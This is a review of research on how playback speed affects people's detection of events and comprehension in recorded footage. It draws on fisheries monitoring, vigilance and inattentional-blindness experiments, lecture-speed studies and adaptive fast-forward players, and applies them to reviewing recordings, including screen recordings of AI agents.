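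Discarded catch was harder. Crews often cut a shark loose in the water or shake a small fish off the hook, so the animal may be in view only briefly. These percentages are calculated from the published totals:

| Discarded catch counted, as a share of the observer's count | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Reviewer 2 | 60% | 72% | 39% |
| Reviewer 3 | 85% | 92% | 83% |
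| All three | 79% | 82% | 69% |

All three reviewers counted the smallest share at 16x, but the third reviewer's share hardly changed. That reviewer also watched 46 of the 72 hauls at 16x, so the combined figure is better than it would be if each reviewer had watched the same number.

The differences between columns don't measure the effect of speed alone. Two different people were supposed to watch each haul outside the 8x set, one at 4x and the other at 16x, but the contractor didn't finish the work. The trips watched at 4x and 16x were partly different, and the 8x trips were separate from both. Stahl and Carnes conclude that trips and reviewers may have varied more than speeds did. Totals can also hide errors, since a fish counted twice cancels one that the reviewer missed.

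Surprisingly, reviewers missed one sea turtle and one dolphin, both protected animals visible in the footage, at 4x but missed none at 16x. Sensor data showed that the line had stopped moving, and the reviewers apparently assumed that the crew was fixing its gear and skipped ahead, when the crew was dealing with the animals. One reviewer at 16x did miss an albatross that another reviewer found at 4x.

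Stahl and Carnes suspect that 4x was so slow that reviewers lost focus or rushed. They may be right, but two skipped animals are weak evidence for this, and better support the view that a stated playback speed means little if reviewers can skip footage. *Electronic Monitoring in the Hawaii based longline fishery*, a later presentation by the American fisheries agency NOAA Fisheries, calls 8x the best speed for attention and accuracy, and notes that no reviewer missed a protected animal at that speed. However, the detections at 8x came from just one turtle and one marine mammal, both found by all three reviewers, compared with 13 turtles found at 4x and 15 at 16x.

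Faster playback also saved less time than it could have, because reviewers slowed down or paused to identify each animal. Twelve hours of hauling would play in an hour and a half at 8x, but NOAA Fisheries gives the actual review time as three hours.

### Event rate and session length

The fishing boat example raises the question of whether faster viewing makes people more or less alert. Laboratory research on sustained attention helps answer it to some extent, though the tasks don't involve video.

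In Norman Mackworth's classic 1948 experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed roughly 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and about a quarter after that.

In 1964, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett had people judge events that appeared either 5 or 30 times a minute and watch for occasional signals among them. People detected far more of the signals at the lower rate. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, declined during a session when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with something they remembered. It declined less when events came slowly, or when people could see everything they had to compare at once.

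Those rates are close to the ones in fishing video. With about 2,700 hooks in 12 hours, a reviewer sees roughly 4 hooks a minute at real speed, 15 at 4x, 30 at 8x and 60 at 16x. Going from real speed to 8x raises the pace about as much as Jerison and Pickett did. But we can't use their results to predict how many fish a reviewer would miss, because faster playback shortens each event, while the events in the laboratory kept their full length.

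Faster playback shortens the session, so someone who gets through a day's recording in one hour at 8x might stay fresher than someone in the fourth hour at 2x. But much of the decline in Mackworth's experiment came within the first hour, so a one-hour session would not avoid it. Mackworth also found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest. Breaks can therefore provide some of the benefit of a short session without reducing the time each event is on screen.

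Professional reviewers also seem to tire quickly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which even expert capsule readers showed fatigue after a single recording. Stahl and Carnes recommend at most six hours of video review a day, with breaks and other duties in between.

Whether to play footage faster or to add breaks depends on the recording. If events last for a minute and almost nothing else happens, higher speed still leaves plenty of time to see them and lets the reviewer finish before attention fades. If events last a second or two, higher speed will shorten the already brief time they are on screen, but may not keep the reviewer more alert.

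### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when targets were rare, and people could look for as long as they liked.

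Wolfe and colleagues later traced most of this effect to the viewers' threshold for reporting. When targets were rare, viewers also made fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity changed little. This matches result A in the first section, which an instruction to report more freely might correct. In practice the effect was hard to reduce, though short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped.

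Playing a recording faster doesn't change the proportion of events that are targets, so speed doesn't cause this problem. But a speed test with many targets, like the one in Stuttgart, makes any speed look safer than it is. Roughly one in nine images in Nakamura's clip showed a lesion (60 out of around 500, a total inferred from the rates and reading times). In Zheng's clips, fewer than one in a thousand did. Nakamura's readers counted up to 85% of the lesion images, while Zheng's, whose test was closer to a real examination, found fewer than half of the lesions at every speed. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to rarity.

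### Events nobody is looking for

Capsule readers and fishing reviewers know at least roughly what they are looking for. People focused on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

The best-known demonstration that people miss unexpected events is a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. People watched two teams pass basketballs and counted one team's passes. Many of those counting the white team's passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *The visible gorilla* (Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with gorillas that crossed at different speeds. Among people counting the white team's passes, 63% noticed a gorilla that took 10 seconds to cross, and 77% noticed one that took 2 seconds. Many people now know the original video, which probably raised both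 figures.

To get around that, Wallisch and colleagues replaced the players with black and white dots. People counted how often the dots of one colour crossed a line, and partway through an extra shape moved across the display. Each person saw it once, because after that it would no longer be unexpected. In the larger of two such experiments, with 2,020 people, the results were:

| Speed of the shape compared with the dots | Time on screen | Noticed, if the shape had the counted colour | Noticed, if it had the other colour |
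|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 13.3 s | 40% | 14% |
| Half | 6.7 s | 50% | 15% |
| Same | 3.3 s | 61% | 9% |
| Twice | 1.7 s | 66% | 15% |
| Four times | 0.8 s | 77% | 30% |
| Eight times | 0.4 s | 73% | 48% |

People were about five times as likely to notice a shape in the other colour when it moved at the fastest speed as when it matched the dots' speed, although the fastest shape was on the screen for only an eighth as long. Wallisch and colleagues argue that fast motion draws attention away from a task, perhaps because in nature it can mean a predator.

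The experiment doesn't show that faster playback makes unexpected events more noticeable. Only the shape sped up while the dots kept their usual speed, so a fast shape stood out. Playing a recording at 8x speeds up everything in it equally. A person who walked at the same pace as the crowd still matches the crowd but leaves the screen sooner. This event would stay in the table's "Same" row, but it would last about 0.4 seconds instead of 3.3, and the table has no results for that combination of speed and duration.

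Faster playback also makes the viewer's main task harder. In a 2009 experiment by Simons and Jensen, people noticed something unexpected much less often when the items they were tracking moved faster. A reviewer struggling to follow the main action at 8x has less attention left for the rest of the picture.

Many important events involve no fast motion, such as a warning appearing in the corner of a screen or a number changing in a spreadsheet.

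### How much a longer look helps

Even if relative speed stays the same, shorter exposure may still affect detection. Kreitz, Furley and Memmert (2015), in *Inattentional blindness is influenced by exposure time not motion speed*, had people count how often moving letters touched a line while an unexpected grey cross went by. People were 1.58 times as likely to notice the cross when it took 4 seconds to move across the display as when it took 1.8 seconds. In a second experiment, which compared 4 seconds with 1.6, they were 1.44 times as likely. Unlike in the 2023 experiments, the faster cross's speed did not draw attention, perhaps because it was at most 1.6 times the letters' speed. Wallisch and colleagues found little benefit from speed below about twice that of the other objects.

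In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) found a much weaker effect of exposure. With the object's speed held constant, 44% of people noticed it when it was visible for 5 seconds, compared with 38.5% when it was visible for 2.67 seconds. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of the shorter exposure to 18 in favour of the longer one. People who noticed the object usually did so soon after it appeared. In the first experiment, 81% of them said they first saw it in the first half of the display.

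If most people who notice an event do so straight away, shortening it from 5 seconds to 2.5 may reduce detection only slightly. That would support playing footage at 2x when the unexpected events in it last several seconds. It would be much weaker support for 8x, where a 5-second event lasts 625 ms, because at some point faster playback also cuts into the first moments, when most people would notice the event.

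Very short exposures do produce many misses. Wood and Simons report that in earlier experiments between 25% and 75% of people missed a small square that appeared for 200 ms during another task. At 8x, the 1.5-second dialogue box from the first section would be on the screen for 188 ms. Those miss rates may not apply to the box, since it is larger than the square and people reviewing a computer screen expect boxes to open. But 188 ms on the screen doesn't guarantee that anyone will see it.

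In most of the 2023 results, what viewers were attending to mattered more than speed. When the shape moved at the same speed as the dots, 61% of people noticed it if it was the colour they were counting, and 9% if it wasn't. Slowing the footage will not necessarily help a reviewer who has been told to watch for the wrong thing. Someone told to follow the mouse pointer may miss a message on the other side of the screen even at real speed. If reviewers can list the kinds of event that worry them, such as messages, changed settings and windows that open by themselves, part of the task becomes a search for known targets.

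## Following speech and explanation at higher speed

Most of the evidence on following an explanation at higher speed comes from studies of students watching lectures. These studies compare faster playback with real speed, which most of the experiments on searching and detecting do not. But they test speeds only up to 2.5x and mainly measure what students remember of a speaker's words, so it is doubtful that their results apply to silent footage.

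### Lectures at 1x to 2.5x

*Learning in double time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) reported an experiment with 231 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students watched two recorded lectures of 13 to 14 minutes, one on valuing property and one on the Roman Empire. Both videos showed slides with the lecturer at one side and had no captions. Each student watched both lectures at one randomly assigned speed: 57 at 1x, 58 at 1.5x, 59 at 2x and 57 at 2.5x. Students were told not to pause the videos or take notes.

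After each lecture the students answered 20 multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. At least a week later they answered 20 different questions on each lecture. Another 123 students answered all the questions without watching the lectures, and got 41% right through guesswork and general knowledge.

The scores below are measured. The last two columns are calculated and show how much of the gain from watching at real speed remained at each higher speed. The gain is the score minus 41%.

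| Playback speed | Score straight afterwards | Score a week later | Gain kept, straight afterwards | Gain kept, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 65% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5x | 60% | 54% | 79% | 72% |
| 2x | 62% | 53% | 88% | 67% |
| 2.5x | 55% | 50% | 58% | 50% |

Only the difference between 1x and 2.5x was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Murphy and colleagues conclude that students can watch at up to 2x with minimal loss of comprehension but should not go faster.

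Students scored 55% after watching the lectures at 2.5x, compared with 65% at real speed. Those who never saw the lectures scored 41%, so students learned about two-fifths less at 2.5x than at real speed. The published effect size of 0.24 standard deviations understates this drop, because the published means and standard deviations imply about 0.7 straight afterwards and 0.6 a week later.

At every speed, the students predicted lower scores than they got. Those who watched at 2x expected 48% and scored 62%. People can feel that they aren't following a clip and still learn a good deal from it, which is another reason for caution about viewers' own ratings of sped-up clips, such as those Song and colleagues collected.

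### Watching twice at 2x

Watching a lecture twice at 2x takes the same time as watching it once at 1x. Murphy and colleagues ran four more experiments, with 106 to 113 students each, to find out whether a second viewing helps. They used the same lectures, so it is possible to line up the results:

| How students watched | Time from last viewing to test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Once at 1x (two experiments) | None | 65% and 64% |
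| Once at 2x | None | 62% |
| Twice at 2x, one straight after the other | None | 63% |
| Twice at 2x, a week apart | None | 63% |
| 1x then 2x, one straight after the other | None | 65% |
| 2x then 1x, one straight after the other | None | 60% |
| 1x, then 2x a week later | None | 64% |
| 2x, then 1x a week later | None | 62% |
| Once at 1x (two experiments) | About a week | 59% and 55% |
| Once at 2x | About a week | 53% |

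Students who watched twice in a row at 2x did no better than those who watched once at 1x. When the two fast viewings were a week apart, students scored 63%, compared with 55% for those who watched once at 1x (p = 0.005, an effect of about half a standard deviation).

This comparison isn't a fair test of watching twice, because students in the 63% group had seen the lecture again just before the test, while the others hadn't seen it for more than a week. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a single viewing at normal speed just before the test might have helped as much.

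The table supports that suggestion. Every group tested right after watching scored between 60% and 65%, however many times they had watched and in whatever order. One viewing at 2x immediately before the test gave 62%, almost the same as two viewings a week apart. The first viewing may therefore have added very little. These comparisons are between experiments with different students, so repetition could still have a small benefit.

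A reviewer who watches a recorded meeting or narrated demonstration on Monday and writes the report the following week should rewatch the important parts before writing. A speed of 2x is probably slow enough for that.

### What the experiments show together

The meta-analysis *Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance* (2025) combines the results of 24 studies that compared lectures at real speed with the same lectures at 1.25x to 2.5x. In ScienceAlert, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce illustrates two of its results with a hypothetical test on which the average score is 75% and students typically vary by 20 points in either direction. Watching at 1.5x would lower the average score by 2 points, and watching at 2.5x would lower it by 17.

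Murphy's results can go on the same scale. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation and multiplying by 20 gives:

| Playback speed | Average loss in the 24 studies | Loss in Murphy's experiment, straight afterwards (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | Small | Not tested |
| 1.5x | 2 points | 7 points |
| 2x | Perhaps 10 points or more (see below) | 4 points |
| 2.5x | 17 points | 14 points |

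The entry for 2x is an estimate. Pearce describes the loss at "2x and above" as moderate to large. By convention, a moderate effect is 0.5 standard deviations and a large one is 0.8, which would be 10 and 16 points here. But *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time* (Moul, 2025) applies the same description only to speeds above 2x. If Pearce's wording is accurate, Murphy's students did better at 2x than most people would.

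According to Moul, the meta-analysis found no evidence that lecture length or test type changed the effect. Age did seem to matter. In one of the studies, faster playback hurt people aged 61 to 94 more than people aged 18 to 36. Weaker memory or less practice with speed controls could explain the difference. Either way, results from undergraduates may be too optimistic for older reviewers.

*Facilitating or hindering learning* (2025), a smaller meta-analysis from China West Normal University, covers 12 papers, eight of them in Chinese. On average, faster playback lowered scores on memory tests by 0.41 standard deviations, or about 8 points on Pearce's imaginary test. Scores on tests that asked students to apply what they had learned fell by 0.50 standard deviations, or about 10 points, though that result was not statistically significant. Students also found fast lectures more mentally demanding.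 These averages mix different speeds, so they don't show the loss at any particular speed.

These estimates may also be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which inflates the published average. The memory results showed signs of this publication bias, although the loss remained after a standard correction. The 37 memory comparisons also come from at most 12 papers, so many of them probably share participants or a lecture.

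Some of the variation between studies comes from the videos themselves:

- **Lecturer on screen.** The loss on memory tests was 1.00 standard deviation when the lecturer was visible and 0.34 when not. A possible reason is that a face and hands moving at high speed draw attention away from the material.
- **Subtitles.** The loss was 0.02 with subtitles and 0.17 without, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both are far below the overall 0.41, so this comparison can't include all the studies, and it is weak evidence that subtitles help.
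- **Difficulty.** In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, 1.5x did no harm when the content was easy but significantly reduced memory scores when it was hard.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Examining the Accelerated Playback Hypothesis of Time-Compression in Multimedia Learning Environments*, gives the name "accelerated playback hypothesis" to the idea that faster playback does not harm learning until it reaches a threshold speed. If this is right, viewers can watch at any speed below the threshold without learning less. But if the loss grows gradually from 1x, every increase in speed reduces learning, even when the reduction is too small to notice.

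The results of the 24 studies fit a gradual loss somewhat better. The losses at 1.25x and 1.5x were each too small to be statistically clear on their own, but they became clear when the researchers combined the two speeds.

### Why a small loss can look like no loss

Many single experiments find no significant loss at 1.5x or 2x, while the average across studies shows a small loss at 1.5x and perhaps a larger one at 2x. Both can be right, because a difference that isn't significant could be due to chance but isn't necessarily zero.

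Yueh, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing speed and experience*, provide a good example. In one of their experiments, 313 adults watched an economics video at 1x or 1.25x and took a five-question quiz. The average score was 2.98 at real speed and 2.71 at 1.25x. With p = 0.086, this falls just short of the usual standard of 0.05, and so it counts as no reliable difference. But the best estimate from the same data is still a loss of about five percentage points. (The experiment also had to discard more than half of the people it recruited, mostly for data-quality reasons, so its results may not apply to less careful viewers.)

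Murphy's result at 2x is also uncertain. Students scored 3 points lower than at 1x, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. A loss of 8 points would be a third of what students learned at 1x.

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose 1.5x speed lowers scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is Pearce's 2 points. An experiment of Murphy's size, with 57 people in each group, would have only about an 8% chance of producing a significant result, and it would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance. Combining 24 experiments of that size, all comparing the same two speeds, would give about 1,370 people in each group and about a 75% chance of a significant result.

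With samples this small, results should be scattered, and they are:

- *Does the Podcast Video Playback Speed Affect Comprehension for Novel Curriculum Delivery?* reports a randomised trial with 54 medical students. Those who watched at 1.5x did significantly worse on one video but not on the other.
- In *Video Playback Speed Influence on Learning Effect*, students did best at 1.25x, with an average of 80, and worst at 2x, with 66. Neither group differed significantly from those who watched at real speed.
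- *The impact of lecture playback speeds on concentration and memory* found no significant difference among medical students at 1.5x or 2x.

A reviewer reading such a study should look for the largest loss that the results don't rule out. A finding of "no significant effect" doesn't show that the speed is safe if the study could easily have missed a loss of 8 points.

Short lectures also don't show what happens over a long session. *The impact of lecture playback speeds on concentration and memory* points out that none of the videos in the earlier experiments it discusses ran longer than 21 minutes, while a typical medical lecture lasts at least 45.

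### How fast speech can go

People usually speak at about 150 words a minute. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1969 review by Foulke and Sticht, which found that listeners' comprehension starts to fall at around 275 words a minute. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* uses a similar figure, 270. The playback speed that brings a speaker to this limit is:

speed at the limit = 275 ÷ words per minute at real speed

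| Words per minute at real speed | Playback speed at which speech reaches 275 words a minute (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 120 | 2.3x |
| 150 | 1.8x |
| 180 | 1.5x |

A setting of 2x can be comfortable to follow with one speaker and too fast with another. A reviewer can check the speaking rate in a recording by counting the words in one minute of the transcript.

Speech becomes hard to follow well before the words become unrecognisable. According to Pearce, people can still make out words at up to 450 a minute. But a listener also has to work out what each sentence means and remember it long enough to connect it with the next. Working memory holds only a little at a time, so when sentences arrive too quickly, new ones displace earlier ones before the listener has finished with them. Faster playback also shortens the pauses in which a listener could catch up.

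The lecturers in Murphy's experiment spoke at 157 and 166 words a minute, so at 2x they reached 314 and 332. Both rates are well over the limit of 275, but the students' scores fell only slightly. Comprehension only begins to fall at that limit, so speech at 314 words a minute may still be understandable. The slides may also have helped, since 28 of the 80 answers appeared on screen as well as in speech. The students were probably used to fast speech too, since 85% of the group that watched no lecture said they usually played lectures faster than normal speed.

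With practice, people can follow faster speech. In a 1965 study by Orr and colleagues, people learned to understand up to 475 words a minute. But ordinary speech played at 4x reaches 600. Even a trained listener would probably miss most of the commentary at that speed, and would do better to read a transcript.

### News, captions and distractions

News is harder to follow at higher speed than a lecture because a bulletin gives many names, places and numbers in a minute or so, and may give each only once.

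Gurdián-Franceschi, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2026), in *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, showed six Spanish television news clips to 146 people, 66 at 1x and 80 at 2x. The clips lasted 11 to 98 seconds at 1x. After the last clip, viewers answered one factual question about each, usually with a single word. They got 45% right at 1x and 34% at 2x. That would be a loss of about 12 points on Pearce's imaginary test, three times the loss Murphy found at 2x.

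Viewers at 2x also rated their own comprehension lower, at 6.1 out of 10 compared with 8.6 at real speed. They found the news less credible too, rating it 7.0 instead of 8.7.

Eye tracking showed that viewers spent 14% of their time looking at the captions in the lower part of the screen at 1x, and 19% at 2x. They may have turned to the text because the speech was hard to follow. But the fast clips lasted half as long, so viewers spent about a third less time reading the captions at 2x. For a clip that lasts 60 seconds at 1x, reading time would fall from about 8.6 seconds to 5.8 seconds.

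Some of the difference in memory may have had other causes. The researchers chose one speed for each day of testing, not for each person, so anything unusual about that day affected everyone tested. They also excluded 21 people from the 1x group and only 5 from the 2x group, mostly because of problems with the eye tracking. The 2x group was on average nearly seven years older, though adjusting for age did not change the main results.

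In *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*, Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that raising the speed to 2.5x did not impair test performance. Their four experiments compared sound alone with sound and pictures, varied the kind of content, and added distractions. The result conflicts with the clear loss at 2.5x in Murphy's experiment and in the 24 studies together. According to Gurdián-Franceschi and colleagues, earlier research suggests that minor distractions make little difference at up to 2x. A reviewer who glances at a message during a lecture can still hear the lecturer, but someone reviewing silent footage misses whatever happens on screen while looking away.

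Taking notes has a similar effect. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* raises the concern that students who divide their attention between a fast lecture and their notes will miss important information. If a reviewer looks down for ten seconds to write, 20 seconds of recording go by at 2x and 80 seconds at 8x. Pausing to write avoids this but uses up some of the time saved.

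In most of the experiments, viewers couldn't pause, rewind or choose their own speed. Viewers who slow down when they stop following the speech might understand more than these results suggest, provided they notice that they have stopped following it.

### From lectures to silent footage

The lecture results don't support watching silent footage at 2x, even though it has no speech to follow. In Murphy's experiment, 51 of the 80 answers were given only in speech, 28 in both speech and pictures, and one only in pictures. Students could have looked away from the screen for long periods and still answered most of the questions.

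The visuals in a lecture are also unusually easy to follow at higher speed. A slide shown for a minute still stays up for 30 seconds at 2x. Murphy and colleagues note that faster playback could make brief images and animations harder to see, and reviewers often need to catch brief images.

Repetition makes an even bigger difference. A lecturer usually states an important point several times, gives an example and comes back to it at the end, so a student who misses it once has another chance to catch it. The table uses invented numbers to show how much repetition can hide missed mentions, assuming that catching one mention doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

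| Chance of catching any one mention or event | Chance of catching a point the lecturer makes three times | Chance of catching an event that happens once |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (slower playback) | 99% | 80% |
| 60% (faster playback) | 94% | 60% |

The faster speed impairs viewers equally in both cases. But scores on a test of the lecture's main points would drop by only 5 percentage points, while a reviewer looking for a single event would miss it 40% of the time instead of 20%. News falls between the two, which may be one reason viewers lost more at 2x with news than with the lectures.

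Students taking a test also get more help than a reviewer does. From a question such as "Which emperor divided the empire?", they know what to search their memory for, and multiple-choice answers let them recognise something they couldn't have recalled. A reviewer has to notice without a prompt that, for example, the agent changed the sharing settings at 14:32.

Students who miss part of a lecture can also work out some answers from the rest, because the parts of an explanation are connected. But if an AI agent works correctly for an hour and then deletes the wrong file, nothing in the earlier work indicates the deletion. A reviewer who misses it and infers what happened from the rest will assume that nothing went wrong.

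Finally, a comprehension score is an average over many questions. Even at real speed, Murphy's students got about a third of the answers wrong, which is acceptable in a course because no single answer matters much. A reviewer who caught 65% of the errors in a recording might still miss the only one that mattered. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so nobody can calculate d' from it.

The lecture results are most relevant when a reviewer needs to understand the general course of events. In Ding and Marchionini's slide shows, speed affected people's grasp of the general subject less than their recognition of objects. A reviewer watching at 4x might likewise report correctly that an agent compared three flights, chose the cheapest and paid for it, but leave out that the agent also ticked a box agreeing to a yearly subscription.

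## Choosing between a constant and a varying speed

At a constant 8x, a reviewer spends as long on a minute of empty corridor as on a minute of burglary. Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues point out in *Learning a Visual Attention Model for Adaptive Fast-Forward in Video Surveillance* that a constant speed overburdens viewers during busy periods of surveillance footage and bores them during idle ones.

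There are three main ways to vary the speed. Viewers can change it by hand, software can cut out the periods when nothing moves, or an adaptive player can show everything but slow down when more is happening.

Viewers who change the speed by hand often do so too late. At 8x, four seconds of footage play in the half second a viewer might take to react, so the 1.5-second dialogue from the first section is over before the viewer can slow down. In *SmartPlayer*, Cheng, Luo and colleagues gave ten people a player with speeds up to 16x and found that the participants set the speed according to the last several minutes of footage. A viewer who does that will tend to be playing at the highest speed when the first event after a long lull appears.

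### What cutting still periods saves

If software removes the still periods and plays the rest at real speed,

overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the recording that is still)

When nothing changes for 70% of a recording, skipping the still parts and playing the rest at normal speed gives an average speed of about 3.3x. Every movement keeps its full time on screen, while a constant 3.3x would cut that time to 30%. The table shows the calculation for an eight-hour recording that is 70% still and a three-second movement, such as someone reaching across a counter.

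| Way of watching | Viewing time | Exposure time of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at 3.3x | 2 h 24 min | 0.9 s |
| Still periods cut, the rest at 1x | 2 h 24 min | 3 s |
| Everything at 8x | 1 h | 0.4 s |
| Still periods cut, the rest at 2.4x | 1 h | 1.25 s |

Cutting the still periods gives the viewer a longer look at each event, but it doesn't improve the event rate. Both methods show the same events in the same viewing time, so the viewer gets no more time per judgement.

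The calculation also works only for things that move. A dialogue box changes the picture when it opens and when it closes, but not in between. Removing every still frame would cut almost all the footage of the box, so the software has to keep some footage after each change. If an hour of recording contains 300 brief changes and the software keeps two seconds after each, about ten minutes remain, and the overall speed is still 6x.

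Playing the still periods very fast is more cautious than cutting them. At 16x, the still 70% of the eight-hour recording would take 21 minutes, for a total of 2 hours 45 minutes. Viewers in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred this approach. They didn't want to skip anything on a first viewing, because the parts between events helped them understand what was happening.

### Speed that follows motion

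The simplest adaptive players measure how much the picture moves. Cheng and colleagues' player estimates how far each pixel's content has moved since the last frame and averages these distances over the whole picture. It plays motionless footage at 16x, footage with the most motion at 1x, and everything else at speeds in between.

Averaging motion over the whole picture hides small movements. If playback slows to 1x when everything in the picture moves at walking pace, one person walking through an otherwise still scene and filling 1% of the picture would slow it only from 16x to about 15.9x.

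Peker and Divakaran (2004), in *Adaptive Fast Playback-Based Video Skimming Using a Compressed-Domain Visual Complexity Measure*, also take account of detail. Fine patterns flicker more than coarse ones when they move, so fast playback blurs them sooner. For a pattern moving straight across its stripes,

flicker rate = speed in pixels per second ÷ width of one repeat in pixels

If stripes repeat every 20 pixels and move 120 pixels a second, each point on the screen goes through six cycles a second. At 5x that becomes 30 cycles a second, roughly the most that Peker and Divakaran say people can see. Stripes twice as wide would reach that limit at 10x. Their player estimates this flicker across the picture and adjusts the speed to keep the flicker constant.

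They argue that this removes the risk of missing an important event, because the player never skips a segment. But a segment can still play too fast for anyone to notice what is in it. They also don't claim that their measure reflects what a scene means, so it can show whether viewers could see the motion but not whether it matters.

### Telling real change from camera noise

Cameras add random speckle to every frame, especially in the dark, and a motion measure can mistake it for activity. A 2011 method from Stuttgart, which Höferlin and colleagues describe, instead measures how much new information each frame adds to the one before. It uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

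divergence of P from Q = 1 ÷ (α − 1) × log Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)

To separate change from noise, we can let P be the distribution of brightness changes between two frames, and Q the distribution that noise alone would produce. Then pᵢ is the share of pixels whose brightness changed by a certain amount, and qᵢ is the share expected from noise alone. If the shares match for every amount, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. The number α, which is positive and not equal to 1, sets how heavily different mismatches count. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the average extra data needed to store the changes using a code designed for noise, so it counts as a measure of information. The symmetric version adds the divergence of Q from P, so the order of the two distributions doesn't matter.

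An invented example shows why this helps:

| Change in a pixel's brightness | Noise alone | Quiet frame | Frame with a person in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 5 levels | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| 40 levels | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The average change is 0.9 levels in the quiet frame and 2.85 in the frame with the person, about three times as much. With α = 0.5, the symmetric divergence is about 75 times as high in the frame with the person. A player that used the average change could play the quiet frame only about three times as fast as the frame with the person, while one that used the divergence could play it much faster.

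The player then converts the measure into a speed. Höferlin and colleagues scale the scores, which they call relevance, so that they average 1 over the recording. The speed at any moment is then

playback speed = overall speed ÷ relevance

At an overall speed of 10x, a moment with twice the average relevance plays at 5x, and one with a tenth of the average plays at 100x. Because each moment is compared with the average, an event's playback speed depends on the rest of the file. Adding an hour of crowd scenes to a quiet recording makes the small events already in it play faster, even if the overall speed stays the same.

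The developers reported advantages over motion-based measures in a qualitative user study, which provides evidence about viewers' impressions rather than their hit rates. Höferlin and colleagues later ran three measures on the four clips from that study, including a new model that estimates how much of the picture would attract a viewer's gaze.

| Clip | Motion | Rényi divergence | Attention model |
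|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded airport | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Airport | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| The same airport clip with added noise | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| Dark scene with noise and low contrast | Failed | Failed | Worked |

"Worked" means that relevance rose and fell with the activity in the scene, as the researchers expected. Rényi divergence probably failed in the dark because people there changed the picture only slightly more than noise did.

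The attention model did best, but it has a drawback for reviewers. It was trained on the eye movements of nine people watching street scenes with no particular task, so it slows down for things people tend to look at anyway and may speed past things they overlook.

A fair comparison of constant and adaptive playback must give both the same viewing time. The demonstration clips for *SpeedNet*, a system trained to estimate how fast things in a video are moving, pair a constant 2x version with an adaptive version of equal length. A test with reviewers would also need to count the events they missed.

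### Slowing down for language

Kurihara (2011), in *CinemaGazer*, uses language to set the speed. The system plays films with subtitles at one speed while a subtitle is on the screen and at a much higher speed the rest of the time. If r is the share of the film without language,

viewing time = film length × (r ÷ speed without language + (1 − r) ÷ speed with language)

In 15 films, the share of running time without language (r) averaged 0.58. A film with that average share, played at 8x in the parts without language and 2x in the rest, would take 28% of its normal length, or about 3.5x overall.

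Kurihara concludes that the speed of the parts without language matters more, because most of a film has no subtitles. That is true when both speeds start out equal, but in this example the parts with language already take up three-quarters of the viewing time, so even cutting everything else would raise the overall speed only to 4.8x.

The system can also set a separate playback speed for each subtitle based on its length and the viewer's reading rate. Viewers had to read about 330 characters a minute on average to keep up with the subtitles in the 15 films. Japanese readers normally read 500 to 1,000, so many subtitles stay on screen longer than necessary.

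By the same calculation, real speed can already be too fast for a screen recording. A reviewer who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read a 20-word dialog box. If an AI agent closes the box after 1.5 seconds, the player would have to slow to 0.3x or pause.

CinemaGazer suits films because viewers can usually follow the plot from the dialogue. In surveillance footage, it would play a silent theft at the higher speed because that part contains no language. Kurihara tested CinemaGazer on ten volunteers with seven minutes of an animated children's film. In several of the tasks, the volunteers chose the highest speed at which they felt they could still understand the film, but the lecture experiments showed that people are poor judges of how much they have understood.

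### What viewers think of shifting speeds

In *ElasticPlay*, Jin, Song and Yatani (2017) asked ten employees of an IT company to watch videos in a third or two-thirds of their normal running time. They tried skipping by hand, changing the speed by hand, watching at a constant speed, and using two adaptive players, one that followed the beat of the sound and one that followed motion.

Participants disliked most of these playback methods. Navigating by hand took too much effort, and one person described landing in the middle of a speech and having to go back and forth to find the right place. Participants could not understand videos at a constant 3x. The adaptive players seemed inconsistent and distorted the meaning. One participant complained that "the speed changes all the time during the speech" and had no idea whether the changes were intentional.

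These are opinions from a small group, and the complaint concerns speech, so it may not apply to silent footage. But the confusion about why the speed was changing could affect any viewer. A reviewer who doesn't know what makes the player speed up can't tell which parts of the footage it is likely to play quickly.

Jin and colleagues responded with a player that lets viewers set how much time they have left, then cuts some shots and speeds up others to fit. It can also display a grid of the shots with their original and shortened lengths, which would help reviewers by showing what they haven't seen.

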